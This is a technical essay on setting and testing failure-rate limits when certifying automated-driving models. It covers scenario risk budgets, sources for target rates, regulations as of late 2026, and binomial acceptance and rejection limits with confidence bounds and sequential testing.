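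| Functional scenario | Exposure | Share of budget | Tolerated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging onto a motorway | Twice an hour | 40% | 1 in 50 million |
| Pedestrian stepping out between parked cars | Once in 100 hours | 30% | 1 in 333,000 |
| Car approaching on the wrong side | Once in 10,000 hours | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Everything not listed | Unknown | 20% | None set |

Splitting merges into day and night no longer gains anything, because the two halves have to share the same 40%.

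There is no formula for the shares. A single rate for all three listed scenarios would be about 1 in 25 million. That would relax the limit on merges and require near-perfection against wrong-way drivers, whom even an alert person sometimes cannot avoid. It makes sense to give more of the budget to scenarios where safety is hard to achieve, but the shares also determine who bears the risk. A company that moves budget from merges to pedestrians shifts risk from its passengers to people on foot without changing the total, so the regulator should probably set the pedestrians' share itself.

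In guidance from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) describe combining the remaining risks from all scenarios into one global figure. They warn that simply adding them up can lead to wrong conclusions, because the dangers that remain after ordinary testing mostly arise in unusual and rare conditions. In the table, for example, a wrong-way car at a merge belongs in two rows, so a plain sum may count it twice. A combination that nobody thought of is counted only in the 20% reserve, which is a guess.

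The guidance also describes dividing a budget inside the vehicle. If a dangerous error happens only when several parts fail at once, the developer can test each part against a looser limit. Suppose a camera misses a pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters and a radar misses one once in 100. If the misses are independent, both happen together once in 100,000 encounters, and the developer can establish the two separate rates with far fewer tests than the combined rate would need. But heavy rain can degrade both sensors, and multiplying their rates then underestimates how often both miss. The method is also less useful for a learned driving model in which a single network takes in all the sensor data, because the certifier may find no separate parts to assign budgets to.

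### Where the target comes from

The overall target usually comes from human crash statistics, the idea of a careful and competent driver, or aviation. These sources lead to quite different limits. The table applies each to a scenario that a vehicle meets once in 1,000 hours, and to a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive 300 hours a year, or 30 million hours in total. The row for careful drivers assumes, for illustration, that they have half as many fatal crashes per hour as the average driver.

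| Source of the target | Rate per hour | Tolerated rate in the scenario | Events per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK drivers, from Myers and Saigol | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ fatal crashes | 1 in 5,900 | 5.1 |
| EU indicative figure | 10⁻⁷ deaths | 1 in 10,000 | 3 |
| Careful drivers, if twice as safe as average | 0.85 × 10⁻⁷ fatal crashes | 1 in 12,000 | 2.6 |
| Aviation | 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures | 1 in a million | 0.03 |

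**Human crash statistics** have the advantage of being based on recorded crashes. Myers and Saigol derived their rate of about one fatal crash per 6 million hours of driving from British government figures for 2018. The public can also understand the resulting promise that the new vehicles will be no more dangerous than existing traffic.

An average lumps together many kinds of driving. Ciuffo and colleagues note that countries and databases differ in which accidents they include, how many go unreported and how they record severity, and that data on the most severe events are scarce. The totals do not separate careful drivers from the rest, or show how many crashes the latest safety technology would have prevented. People involved in fatal accidents are also not typical of competent drivers. The guidance therefore recommends comparing each vehicle with a similar service in similar conditions,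 such as a robotaxi with taxis, a driverless shuttle with buses and an automated lorry with lorries. Where the data are too poor for that, it suggests the manufacturer set a more ambitious target to offset the uncertainty.

The unit also affects how strict the limit is. A limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour allows one death per billion kilometres for a vehicle averaging 100 km/h, but five for a shuttle averaging 20 km/h. A limit per kilometre or per trip, both of which the guidance allows, would protect the shuttle's passengers better.

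**The careful and competent driver** is a stricter standard, because it leaves out drunk, tired and reckless driving. It also matches how the law treats people, since British law already uses it to define careless driving. Myers and Saigol cite that definition as an example of the subjective comparisons that existing rules rely on. A certifier can apply the standard to a single scenario, unlike a national crash rate, by asking whether such a driver would have avoided the crash.

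But nobody keeps crash statistics for careful and competent drivers. To get the halved rate in the table, a certifier would have to know, for example, that careful drivers do 70% of the driving and have 35% of the fatal crashes. Police records may show who crashed, but not how many hours everyone else spent driving carefully. The certifier therefore has to choose a substitute, such as a model of a reference driver with a stated reaction time and braking strength, or a list of behaviours such as slowing down near a school. A British proposal of May 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would accept either approach if the manufacturer explains how it determined and applied the standard and takes account of national differences. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same standard with different failure rates.

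**The aviation figure** is the strictest. According to Levy and Perl, aircraft industry guidelines allow a safety-critical function such as flight control to fail at most once in a billion hours. The argument for applying this limit to driving is that experts settled on it over decades and the public trusts the result. They add that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under the corresponding standard, DO-178.

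That record deserves some caution because the paper they cite for it dates from 2011, before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which flight-control software pushed the nose down as designed, but in response to false sensor data. A low software failure rate doesn't rule out mistakes in what the designers specified. The aviation figure also applies to one function of an aircraft, whereas the road figures count all fatal crashes or deaths, so one can't directly replace the other. To verify the aviation figure, authorities rely on traceable requirements and code inspection rather than counting failures over a billion flight hours. Neither requirements tracing nor code inspection works well on a neural network, so a certifier who borrows the figure would lack the evidence that made it credible in aviation.

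A stricter limit can also keep vehicles off the road that are safer than human drivers. Read as a limit on fatal crashes, 10⁻⁹ per hour is 170 times stricter than the British human rate, so it would exclude a vehicle 50 times safer than current drivers. However, Ciuffo and colleagues point out that society may accept fewer crashes from automated vehicles than from ordinary ones, and that it may be good practice to tighten the criteria over time. Crash statistics for comparable driving, adjusted downwards to approximate careful drivers, seem the most defensible starting point, because a critic can check every step of the adjustment.

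### Fixing the number before anyone measures

Whatever the source, somebody has to commit to a figure before the model is tested, because a certifier who already knows that a promising model fails 1.3% of scenarios will be tempted to find 1.5% tolerable. To prevent this, Levy and Perl propose dividing certification into two stages. First, a public authority announces the acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions in which it applies. Then the developer measures the system, which passes only if a statistical upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than the announced figure.

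They argue mainly that the acceptable probability is a value judgement, which engineering cannot supply. They compare it to a speed limit. Society accepts, in return for mobility, that some people will die even on roads where everyone obeys the limit. Announcing the figure makes the same kind of trade openly, so that people whom the system might hurt can contest it. It also lets anyone repeat the test later against the same figure and show that a certificate was wrong. Myers and Saigol likewise leave the choice of λ to regulators, after consulting those affected.

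The comparison with speed limits is only partly convincing, because a speed limit controls what a driver does, while an acceptable failure probability is a promise about the outcome. The police can check a driver's speed in seconds. Nobody promises that a road with a 50 km/h limit will have a particular number of deaths, and the authority can lower the limit if too many people die there.

Levy and Perl leave open how an authority would arrive at the number, and they acknowledge that tasks such as real-time collision avoidance have no existing consensus or historical accident record to draw on. An authority that sets the number early is partly guessing what the technology can achieve. A number that is too low would prevent anyone from deploying, while one that is too high would give developers who have met it little reason to improve. Those developers may even gain a legal defence, since Levy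 and Perl expect that courts could come to treat a certified failure rate as a benchmark. A scheduled review of the number would help with the first two problems, as long as the authority doesn't hold it while an applicant is waiting for a verdict.

The measuring stage has more serious weaknesses. In the proposed test of an emergency braking camera, a program takes images in which the network has correctly detected a pedestrian. It creates random variations of each image, such as by adding glare or noise, and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If those scores follow a bell curve, sometimes after a mathematical transformation, the program can calculate how often a variation would make the network miss the pedestrian, even if the sample contained no misses. It then averages these rates over the images and adds a margin for sampling error.

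Because the test starts only from images that the network gets right, a network that misses one pedestrian in 20 outright could still be certified on its results for the other 19. The test also gives a failure probability per varied image, while the announced limit is 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. A camera recording 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, but the certifier cannot convert between the two by multiplying by 108,000, because one missed image rarely causes a crash and successive images are nearly alike. Someone has to work out how misses lead to crashes, and Myers and Saigol's method uses exposure and severity for this step.

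If the scores do not follow a bell curve, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the conditions until the scores do and flagging the rest as uncertified, but the excluded conditions may well be the dangerous ones. An allowance of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence would require about 2 × 10¹⁸ images by the formula they use for the sampling margin. Their braking example describes the procedure but does not report a failure rate for any real system, and they name a trial on a deployed system as a priority for future work.

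None of these problems undermines the idea of announcing the limit first. A certifier can do that and then count failed scenarios in the ordinary way. In the running example, the certifier would publish the 1% limit, the definition of failure, the source of the 2,000 scenarios and the exposure figures before the developer submits a model.

### What regulators require in late 2026

Levy and Perl write that no major framework puts a number on acceptable risk. The European Union comes closest, but its number isn't binding, and the manufacturer, not the authority, chooses the criterion.

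#### European Union

EU Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to define acceptance criteria for the risk that remains after testing, taking account of accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art, where available. A footnote gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on EU accidents involving buses, coaches, lorries and cars. Ciuffo and colleagues stress that this is only an example and that manufacturers may use other measures, including qualitative ones, if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar services.

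Alongside that criterion, the vehicle has to meet general performance requirements and specific ones for a minimum set of traffic scenarios. The approval authority also checks selected points from the manufacturer's documents in track and road tests. According to the regulation's fifth recital, such documents are needed to supplement the tests because these systems are complex. So the EU combines set requirements with something close to a safety case, rather than approving a vehicle for failing less than a stated share of scenarios.

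A weighted failure rate can still form part of the evidence. One method in the Joint Research Centre's guidance is to sample concrete scenarios in simulation, weight them by how often they occur and estimate the rate and severity of collisions. Another is to run a particular software version through recordings of entire real trips and compare the estimated collisions with human benchmarks. Manufacturers may use these methods or propose others. Any such figure stays relevant after approval, because every year the manufacturer must show the authority that performance on the road is consistent with the assessment made before approval.

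#### United Nations

The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted its rules for autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of Regulation No. 185, under the 1958 agreement, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under the 1998 agreement. Both rest on the safety case and the careful-driver standard. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the January draft of the technical regulation avoided a single pass-or-fail measure of performance. A share of failed scenarios can therefore support a safety case but does not decide approval.

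A guidance document may give more detail on how to apply the careful-driver standard. It covers ordinary, critical and failure situations and the structure of the safety case. The UN working party has sent it forward for possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Regulation No. 185 cannot count as adopted under the treaty before the end of January 2027.

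#### United Kingdom

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to prepare a statement of safety principles. They must frame it so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and so that road safety in Great Britain is better with these vehicles than without them. A vehicle slightly safer than the average driver would improve road safety overall but could still be less safe than a careful and competent driver.

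The Act does not set a failure rate, a list of required tests or a permitted share of failed scenarios. The British proposal on the UN guidance likewise leaves the manufacturer to explain how it has applied the careful-driver standard. An applicant who wants to use an invalidation rate therefore has to argue that a careful and competent driver would do no better in the same scenarios.

#### China

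China helped to draft the UN technical regulation and is writing its own mandatory rules. In January 2026 its representative told the UN working party that the national regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to a session record on GlobalAutoRegs. The safety case at the centre of the UN draft is therefore a likely starting point in China too. The additions matter most to a developer because detailed provisions can include compulsory tests, and a low failure rate elsewhere does not make up for failing one. A developer should check the Chinese standard test by test before assuming that evidence prepared for a UN approval will be enough.

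#### United States

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, does not approve vehicles on the basis of a failure rate or anything else. The federal safety standards cover matters such as brakes and mirrors. NHTSA examined 81 of these standards in a research project on how they could apply to automated vehicles.

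The UN's technical regulation does not change this by itself. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in the agreement is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of a new technical regulation, and must give the UN forum its reasons in writing if it decides it cannot. Before the vote, the agency asked the public whether the draft was technically sound, whether it conflicted with existing federal standards and how it might affect innovation. If the United States adopted the rules in full, manufacturers would have to prepare a safety case, but they would still have no set failure rate to meet.

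Federal oversight of how these vehicles drive currently depends largely on what happens after they reach the road. Companies must report certain incidents involving automated driving systems, and in March 2026 NHTSA (2026) asked to extend that requirement for three years in a streamlined form. The reports could eventually help show whether a manufacturer chose a sensible target, but someone would have to divide the number of incidents by the hours driven to get a rate comparable with λ.

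## Placing the acceptance and rejection limits

A certifier who has published a tolerated failure rate of 1% still has to decide how many failures to allow in a test of a given length. If the limit is 1% of the scenarios, a short test will let through models that fail far more often.

### Why a percentage needs a sample size

In a test of 100 scenarios, the rule "accept at 1% or less" allows one failure. A model with a true failure rate of 3% averages three failures, but about 19% of the time it has at most one and passes. In a test of 1,000 scenarios, the rule allows 10 failures and the same model averages 30, so it passes about twice in 100,000 tests.

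Good models are also more likely to exceed the limit on a short test. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% exceeds it about 9% of the time on 100 scenarios and about 1% of the time on 1,000. If the rule gives only a percentage, the risk of a wrong verdict depends on whoever chooses the test length.

Researchers on automated driving have been slow to settle how long a test should be. In *Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling*, Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021) wrote that it was still unclear how the number of sampled scenarios relates to the verdict. They wanted to show that a vehicle stays safe from every starting position in a stated region, which is a much stronger claim than a low failure rate. Other testers stop when their scenarios have covered enough of the possible speeds, gaps and so on, but Zhao and colleagues point out that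 even full coverage leaves the probability of a crash unknown. For a plain failure rate, factory inspectors have had a fairly simple way to decide how long to test for decades.

### Two one-sided tests

Myers and Saigol describe two opposite claims that a certifier can test. The first is that the model's true failure rate is at or above the tolerated rate. A certifier who starts from this claim treats the model as unproven and approves it only if it has so few failures that the claim becomes hard to believe. A certifier can instead start from the claim that the true failure rate is at or below the tolerated rate, presuming that the model is good enough and rejecting it only if it has surprisingly many failures.

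The three-way rule uses both claims. The model is accepted if the result disproves "at or above" and rejected if it disproves "at or below". If the result disproves neither, it falls in the intermediate band.

Both tests use the binomial distribution. If n independent scenarios each have a chance p of failure, the probability of exactly k failures is:

P(X = k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

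The part in square brackets is the number of ways to choose which k scenarios fail, and the rest is the probability of each of those ways.

To place the acceptance limit, the certifier sets p to 1%, the lowest rate in the "at or above 1%" range. A higher rate would make a low count even less likely, so a limit that is strict enough at 1% is also strict enough at any higher rate. The certifier then adds up the probabilities of 0 failures, 1 failure, 2 failures and so on, stopping before the total exceeds 5%. With 2,000 scenarios, the chance of 12 failures or fewer is 3.8% and the chance of 13 or fewer is 6.5%, so the acceptance limit is 12.

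The rejection limit comes from adding up the same probabilities, starting from the highest number of failures. The chance of 29 or more failures is 3.4% and the chance of 28 or more is 5.2%, so 29 is the lowest limit that keeps the risk below 5%. A result of 13 to 28 failures is undecided. Neither risk is exactly 5% because failures come in whole numbers.

### The exact confidence bound

A certifier can reach the same verdicts by calculating confidence bounds, which also show how good or bad the model could plausibly be. Clopper and Pearson published the usual method in 1934. For k observed failures, it finds two values of p:

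- the upper bound, at which P(X ≤ k) = 5%
- the lower bound, at which P(X ≥ k) = 5%

The certifier accepts the model if the upper bound is below 1% and rejects it if the lower bound is above 1%. These are the bounds around the two limits, with 20 failures for comparison:

| Failures in 2,000 | Observed rate | Lower bound | Upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.60% | 0.35% | 0.97% | Accept |
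| 13 | 0.65% | 0.38% | 1.03% | Undecided |
| 20 | 1.00% | 0.66% | 1.45% | Undecided |
| 28 | 1.40% | 0.997% | 1.91% | Undecided |
| 29 | 1.45% | 1.04% | 1.97% | Reject |

In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.95, k + 1, n − k) gives the upper bound and BETA.INV(0.05, k, n − k + 1) gives the lower. *Confidence intervals*, from the online handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has a worked example for checking the formulas. Four defects in 20 parts should give bounds of about 7.1% and 40.1%.

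Many textbooks use a simpler approximation, which adds 1.645 standard errors to the observed rate, but it is not accurate enough here. It would accept a model with 13 failures, and a model with a true rate of exactly 1% has 13 or fewer failures 6.5% of the time, more than the promised 5%. Lu (2020), in *Estimating Instrument Performance*, warns that this approximation can be unsuitable even for fairly large samples. One-sided bounds are especially difficult because counts of rare failures have a longer tail on the high side. *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion* (2009) also describes this difficulty.

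The Clopper-Pearson bounds avoid this by being conservative. Scholz (2007) explains that they are "exact" in the sense that their lowest probability of covering the true rate equals the stated confidence level. For most true rates, the probability is slightly higher.

The 5% is the chance that a model with a true rate of 1% passes, not the share of approved models that are bad. Suppose developers submit 100 models, of which 90 have a true rate barely above 1% and 10 have a true rate of 0.5%. The test will accept about three of the 90 and about eight of the 10, so roughly 30% of the approvals are wrong. ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012), a guide to deciding whether a measured item meets its requirements, includes methods for setting limits so that an accepted item probably conforms. To get that assurance, a certifier needs some idea of how good the submitted models usually are,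 which nobody knows well for a new kind of vehicle.

### How often each outcome occurs

An operating characteristic is a curve or table that shows how likely a test is to accept products of different true quality. The certifier should publish one together with the limits, because it tells a developer how good a model has to be. Here it is for 2,000 scenarios:

| True rate | Average failures | Accepted (12 or fewer) | Undecided (13 to 28) | Rejected (29 or more) |
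|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 8 | 93.7% | 6.3% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.5% | 10 | 79.2% | 20.8% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.7% | 14 | 35.8% | 64.2% | 0.03% |
| 1.0% | 20 | 3.8% | 92.8% | 3.4% |
| 1.5% | 30 | 0.02% | 40.2% | 59.8% |

The test rarely accepts or rejects a model wrongly, but it often reaches no verdict. This happens about 93% of the time for a model whose true failure rate is exactly the tolerated rate, and nearly two-thirds of the time for a model with a true rate of 0.7%, which is comfortably better than required. A model needs a true rate of about 0.38%, well under half the tolerated rate, to be accepted 95% of the time.

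A longer test narrows the band. The following table applies the same 1% and the same 5% risks to tests of different lengths:

| Scenarios | Accept at or below | Reject at or above | True rate accepted 95% of the time | True rate rejected 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Never | 4 (4%) | None | 7.6% |
| 500 | 1 (0.2%) | 10 (2%) | 0.07% | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 4 (0.4%) | 16 (1.6%) | 0.20% | 2.3% |
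| 2,000 | 12 (0.6%) | 29 (1.45%) | 0.38% | 1.9% |
| 10,000 | 83 (0.83%) | 118 (1.18%) | 0.70% | 1.4% |

At 10,000 scenarios, only observed failure rates from 0.84% to 1.17% leave the result undecided. The width of this band shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of scenarios, so halving it takes about four times as many. However long the test, though, a model whose true failure rate is exactly 1% will usually be left undecided. This happens 91% of the time at 10,000 scenarios, and by design the figure never falls below 90%.

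A test of 100 scenarios is too short to accept any model, because even a model with a 1% failure rate has a 37% chance of passing them all. To be accepted, a model must pass at least 299 scenarios without a failure. ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise when a driving system works as designed, has a comparable rule for road testing. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) gives its formula, in which the distance to drive without a hazardous event is −ln(α) divided by the tolerated number of events per kilometre, where α is the allowed chance of a false pass. With α at 5% and a limit of 1% per scenario, this formula gives 300 scenarios. Very rare outcomes require an unmanageable number of runs. In Myers and Saigol's example of fatal crashes, even 10 million runs without a failure are too few.

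The limits are valid only for the number of scenarios that the certifier fixed in advance. If the certifier runs more scenarios after a disappointing result and treats the new total as the planned number, the chance of a false acceptance rises above 5%.

Approving every model that the test does not reject would remove the band, but it can let substandard models pass. Lu illustrates this with an instrument that should detect its target at least 95% of the time. The tester runs 20 trials and rejects the instrument only if it misses four or more targets. An instrument that misses 10% of targets, twice the permitted share, would then pass 87% of the time, and one that misses 20% would pass 41% of the time.

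In the running example, this rule would approve any model with 28 failures or fewer, so a model with a true rate of 1.5% would pass 40% of the time. On 100 scenarios, a model with a true rate of 3% would pass 65% of the time. Myers and Saigol acknowledge that the approach spares a very safe vehicle an enormous number of tests, but they add that failing to prove a vehicle unsafe is different from proving it safe. Presuming that the model is good also gives the developer of a weak model a reason to choose the shortest test available, whereas a short test only makes approval less likely if the developer has to disprove the "at or above" hypothesis. That seems to me a decisive reason to put the burden of proof on the developer.

 

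### When the two mistakes cost different amounts

Allowing a 5% chance of each mistake is a convention. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* gives typical values from 1% to 20% for either. In factory inspection, the chance of rejecting a good batch is called the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one is called the consumer's risk, because those are the parties harmed. With a driving model, the consumer's risk falls mostly on people other than the car's buyer.

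If one mistake costs more than the other, the certifier can allow less of it and move the corresponding limit. With 2,000 scenarios and a tolerated rate of 1%, the options include these:

| False acceptance allowed | False rejection allowed | Accept at or below | Reject at or above | 0.5% model accepted | 1.5% model rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 12 | 29 | 79% | 60% |
| 1% | 5% | 9 | 29 | 46% | 60% |
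| 1% | 10% | 9 | 27 | 46% | 73% |
| 10% | 1% | 13 | 32 | 86% | 38% |

Cutting the chance of false acceptance from 5% to 1% lowers the acceptance limit by only three failures, but a model with a 0.5% failure rate, half the tolerated rate, then has less than a 50% chance of passing. Running more scenarios can raise that chance. With 3,400 scenarios and an acceptance limit of 20 failures, the same model passes about 80% of the time, and the chance of false acceptance stays below 1%.

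A false acceptance does more harm in a larger fleet. The fleet in the earlier example drives 30 million hours a year, so at two motorway merges an hour it makes 60 million merges. If the certifier wrongly approves a model with a true rate of 1.5%, the fleet makes 300,000 more merges with too little margin each year than the certifier meant to tolerate. A false rejection delays the developer and perhaps requires another test. It can also lead to deaths if the refused model would have replaced worse human drivers, so it is unwise either to ignore this risk or to try to eliminate it. For close merges, a 5% risk of each error is reasonable. For failures that injure people, a certifier should allow a false acceptance risk of 1% or less and require the longer test needed to achieve it.

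Factory sampling tables favour the producer. Most start from an acceptance quality limit (AQL), which *Attribute Sampling Plans* defines as the agreed maximum share of defective parts. A batch exactly at that share is accepted with a probability of one minus the producer's risk, so 95% if that risk is 5%. By contrast, a model exactly at the tolerated rate in the running example is accepted 3.8% of the time.

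A US federal rule for inspecting food containers, reproduced by CustomsMobile, leaves a band between its acceptance and rejection limits. For an acceptable quality level (AQL) of 0.25%, the inspector checks 228 containers, accepts the batch if none is defective and rejects it if three or more are. If one or two are defective, the inspector checks another 288 and accepts the batch if the total is three or fewer. By the binomial formula, a batch with 0.25% defective passes about 95% of the time, and a batch with 0.5% defective passes 74% of the time.

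Factories can tolerate such leniency because more batches follow. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the current international standard for AQL sampling, is meant for a continuing series of batches from one producer and one process. If quality slips, its switching rules require tightened inspection or an end to sampling inspection. Type approval is a single decision, so the certifier can't tighten inspection on a later batch. A certifier who looks up "1%" in an AQL table will get a plan that approves most models with a 1% failure rate and many with higher rates.

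Inspectors also have a method that suits certification better because it uses separate good and bad rates. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* gives two equations, which set the probability of acceptance to 1 − α at the good rate and β at the bad rate, where α is the producer's risk and β is the consumer's. The equations have no direct solution, but a computer can solve them together by trial and error to find the number of items to test and a single acceptance limit.

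To accept a model with a 0.5% failure rate at least 95% of the time and one with a 1% rate at most 5% of the time, the certifier can run about 3,140 scenarios and accept the model if it fails at most 22. Every model is then either accepted or rejected, with no band in between. However, the result for a model whose true rate lies between 0.5% and 1% depends largely on chance, and one with a rate of 0.7% passes about 56% of the time. The certifier also can no longer assume that a rejected model's rate is probably above 1%.

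### Too little evidence, or a rate in between

So far, a result in the band has meant that the test was too short to show whether the model's failure rate is above or below 1%. NIST describes the same situation in double sampling, where the first sample can result in "no decision" and the inspector takes another. *Statistical methods*, an international guideline on assessing whether products meet requirements, also includes a two-stage assessment to reduce the risk of a wrong decision.

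A regulator can also create a band on purpose by accepting models below one fault rate and rejecting those above a higher one. Myers and Saigol mention that risk criteria often include a level at which a hazard may be accepted if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. A model at that level has a known fault rate, but it is still unclear whether the developer could reasonably reduce it.

The same test result can fall in either kind of band, depending on the certifier's limits. Suppose a model fails 20 of 2,000 scenarios, giving bounds of 0.66% and 1.45%. If the certifier has a single tolerated rate of 1%, the bounds lie on both sides of it, and more scenarios might show which side the true rate is on. If the certifier instead accepts models below 0.5% and rejects those above 2%, both bounds lie between those limits. The test has then already shown that the model is mediocre, and further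 testing would only make the estimate of its failure rate more precise.

With two policy rates, a result can still be inconclusive. Eight failures in 2,000 give bounds of 0.20% and 0.72%, on either side of 0.5%, so the certifier cannot yet tell whether the model is good or middling. The verdict "intermediate" alone does not distinguish an inconclusive result from a middling model. The certifier should state the two bounds and the policy rates next to the verdict, so the developer knows whether to ask for a longer test or improve the model.

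Policy rates are more useful when simulated tests are very long. Lu notes that with a large enough sample, a test can reject a claim even though the true value is practically the same as the claimed one. In a million scenarios, a test against a tolerated rate of 1% would reject a model with 10,200 failures, although its observed rate is 1.02% and no one could notice the difference on the road. The simulator's error would probably be larger than that difference. A regulator who had set policy rates of 0.8% and 1.2% would treat the model as borderline.

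### Variants of one situation

All of these limits are valid only if the 2,000 scenarios are independent. Some scenarios can be much harder than others, provided the tester draws each one separately from the whole source. Zhao and colleagues caution that independence and a constant failure probability may not hold in practice, for example when developers update the software or the surroundings change. The certifier can prevent updates by freezing the software during the test. A more common threat to independence is a test set made of many versions of a few situations.

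The pipeline in *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) takes one source scenario and a plain-language instruction, and generates variants that change exactly one measured factor, such as the speed of the surrounding traffic, while keeping the route and other conditions the same. It also checks that each placed object settles within 10 mm of its intended position. Developers can use these variants to find the speed at which a model begins to fail. But if the model misjudges a junction when the surrounding traffic moves at 50 km/h, it will very likely misjudge it at 51 km/h too, so the second failure adds little information.

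Survey statisticians have a formula for this, since people in one household also tend to give similar answers. If each family has m variants and the results within a family have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of scenarios is:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Each variant counts as one independent scenario if the correlation within a family is 0, but the whole family counts as only one if the correlation is 1. With 100 families of 20 variants and a correlation of 0.2, the 2,000 runs count as 2,000 / 4.8, or about 417, independent scenarios.

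For 417 scenarios, the acceptance limit is zero failures. If a certifier ignores the correlation and keeps the limit of 12 failures in 2,000 scenarios, a driving model with a true failure rate of 1% passes about 24% of the time, though the certifier promised at most 5%. The 24% figure assumes a standard model of clustered results, in which each family has its own failure rate drawn from a beta distribution.

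The correlation between runs in the same family is unknown before the test, but the spread of failures across families gives some indication of it. If 2,000 runs were independent, a model with a true failure rate of 1% would fail in about 18 of the 100 families. With a correlation of 0.2, it would fail in about seven. So when 20 failures occur in only a handful of families, the certifier should suspect that the test provides less evidence than 2,000 independent runs would.

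Adding families helps far more than adding variants. At the same correlation, 2,000 runs are equivalent to about 1,111 independent scenarios when split into 400 families of five, and about 1,667 when split into 1,000 families of two. The simplest arrangement is to draw one variant at random from each of 2,000 families for the certification count, and to leave the full sweeps to the developer for finding faults.

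## Choosing what to do with a result between the limits

A model that fails between 13 and 28 of the 2,000 scenarios in the running example is neither accepted nor rejected, and the developer still needs an answer. The certifier has five to choose from, and each is right only for some results:

| Response | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Test more | The failures are minor, and the observed rate is far enough from 1% for an affordable test to settle the question |
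| Approve a smaller operational design domain | The failures cluster in conditions that the vehicle can recognise and avoid, and the model passes a new test in the rest |
| Grant a provisional permit with monitoring | The failures are minor, a small fleet would do tolerable harm even at the upper confidence bound, and something other than the model can count failures on the road |
| Require retraining | The test has shown the model to be mediocre, or settling the question would cost more than improving the model |
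| Refuse | The model broke a rule that allows no breach, its failures are severe, or the developer has no credible repair |

### Running more scenarios

The obvious next step, running another 2,000 scenarios and judging all 4,000 together, gives a weak model a second chance to pass. The certifier would already have accepted 12 or fewer failures in the first 2,000, and now also accepts 29 or fewer in all 4,000, which is the limit for a test planned at that size from the start. By the exact binomial calculation, a model with a true failure rate of 1% then passes 6.6% of the time, more than the promised 5%. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* describes this problem, usually called optional stopping, in road testing.

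Discarding the first result and running a new test of 2,000 is worse if the certifier does it repeatedly. In each test, a model with a true rate of exactly 1% has a 3.8% chance of acceptance and a 3.4% chance of rejection. If the certifier repeats the test until the result falls outside the band, it will accept the model about 53% of the time.

Factory inspectors avoid this by planning the second sample before they take the first. SAS's *Types of Sampling Plans* describes double sampling, in which the inspector compares the combined count from both samples with a new limit. In the running example, the certifier can keep the first limit at 12 and lower the combined limit from 29 to 27. A model with a 1% failure rate then passes 4.8% of the time over both stages. A model with a 0.5% rate passes about 96% of the time, up from 79% after the first stage alone, and a model with a 0.7% rate passes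 about 55% of the time, up from 36%.

In SAS's version, the second stage always ends in acceptance or rejection, because the rejection number is one more than the acceptance number. This rule would reject a model with 28 failures in 4,000, an observed rate of 0.7%. A driving certifier can leave such a result undecided instead.

A second sample can protect the producer while slightly increasing the customer's risk of accepting a bad design. RAC, the US Defense Department's Reliability Analysis Center, presents double sampling as a way to avoid wrong decisions and illustrates it with devices that should survive a 20-hour mission 90% of the time. The tester tries 20 devices, passes the design if 16 or more survive, fails it if 13 or fewer do, and tries another 20 if 14 or 15 survive. The second stage raises the chance of passing from 95.7% to 98.2% for a design with 90% survival. The same formula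 gives an increase from 63% to 67% for a design with only 80% survival.

More testing is worth the money only if the true failure rate is not close to the tolerated rate. A model with a true rate of 0.7% needs about 10,000 test scenarios for a 95% chance of acceptance, but one with a rate of 0.9% needs about 100,000.

### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

A certifier can also plan from the start to keep testing until the evidence is strong enough. The standard method is the sequential probability ratio test, from Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). It needs two failure rates instead of one, a good rate p₀ and a bad rate p₁, here 0.5% and 1%. The certifier allows a chance α of rejecting a model at the good rate and a chance β of accepting one at the bad rate, both 5%.

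The test tracks how many times more likely the results would be at the bad rate than at the good one. After n scenarios with k failures, that ratio is:

R = (p₁ / p₀)ᵏ × [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ⁻ᵏ

After each scenario, the certifier does one of three things:

- accept the model if R is at or below β / (1 − α)
- reject it if R is at or above (1 − β) / α
- run another scenario if R is between them

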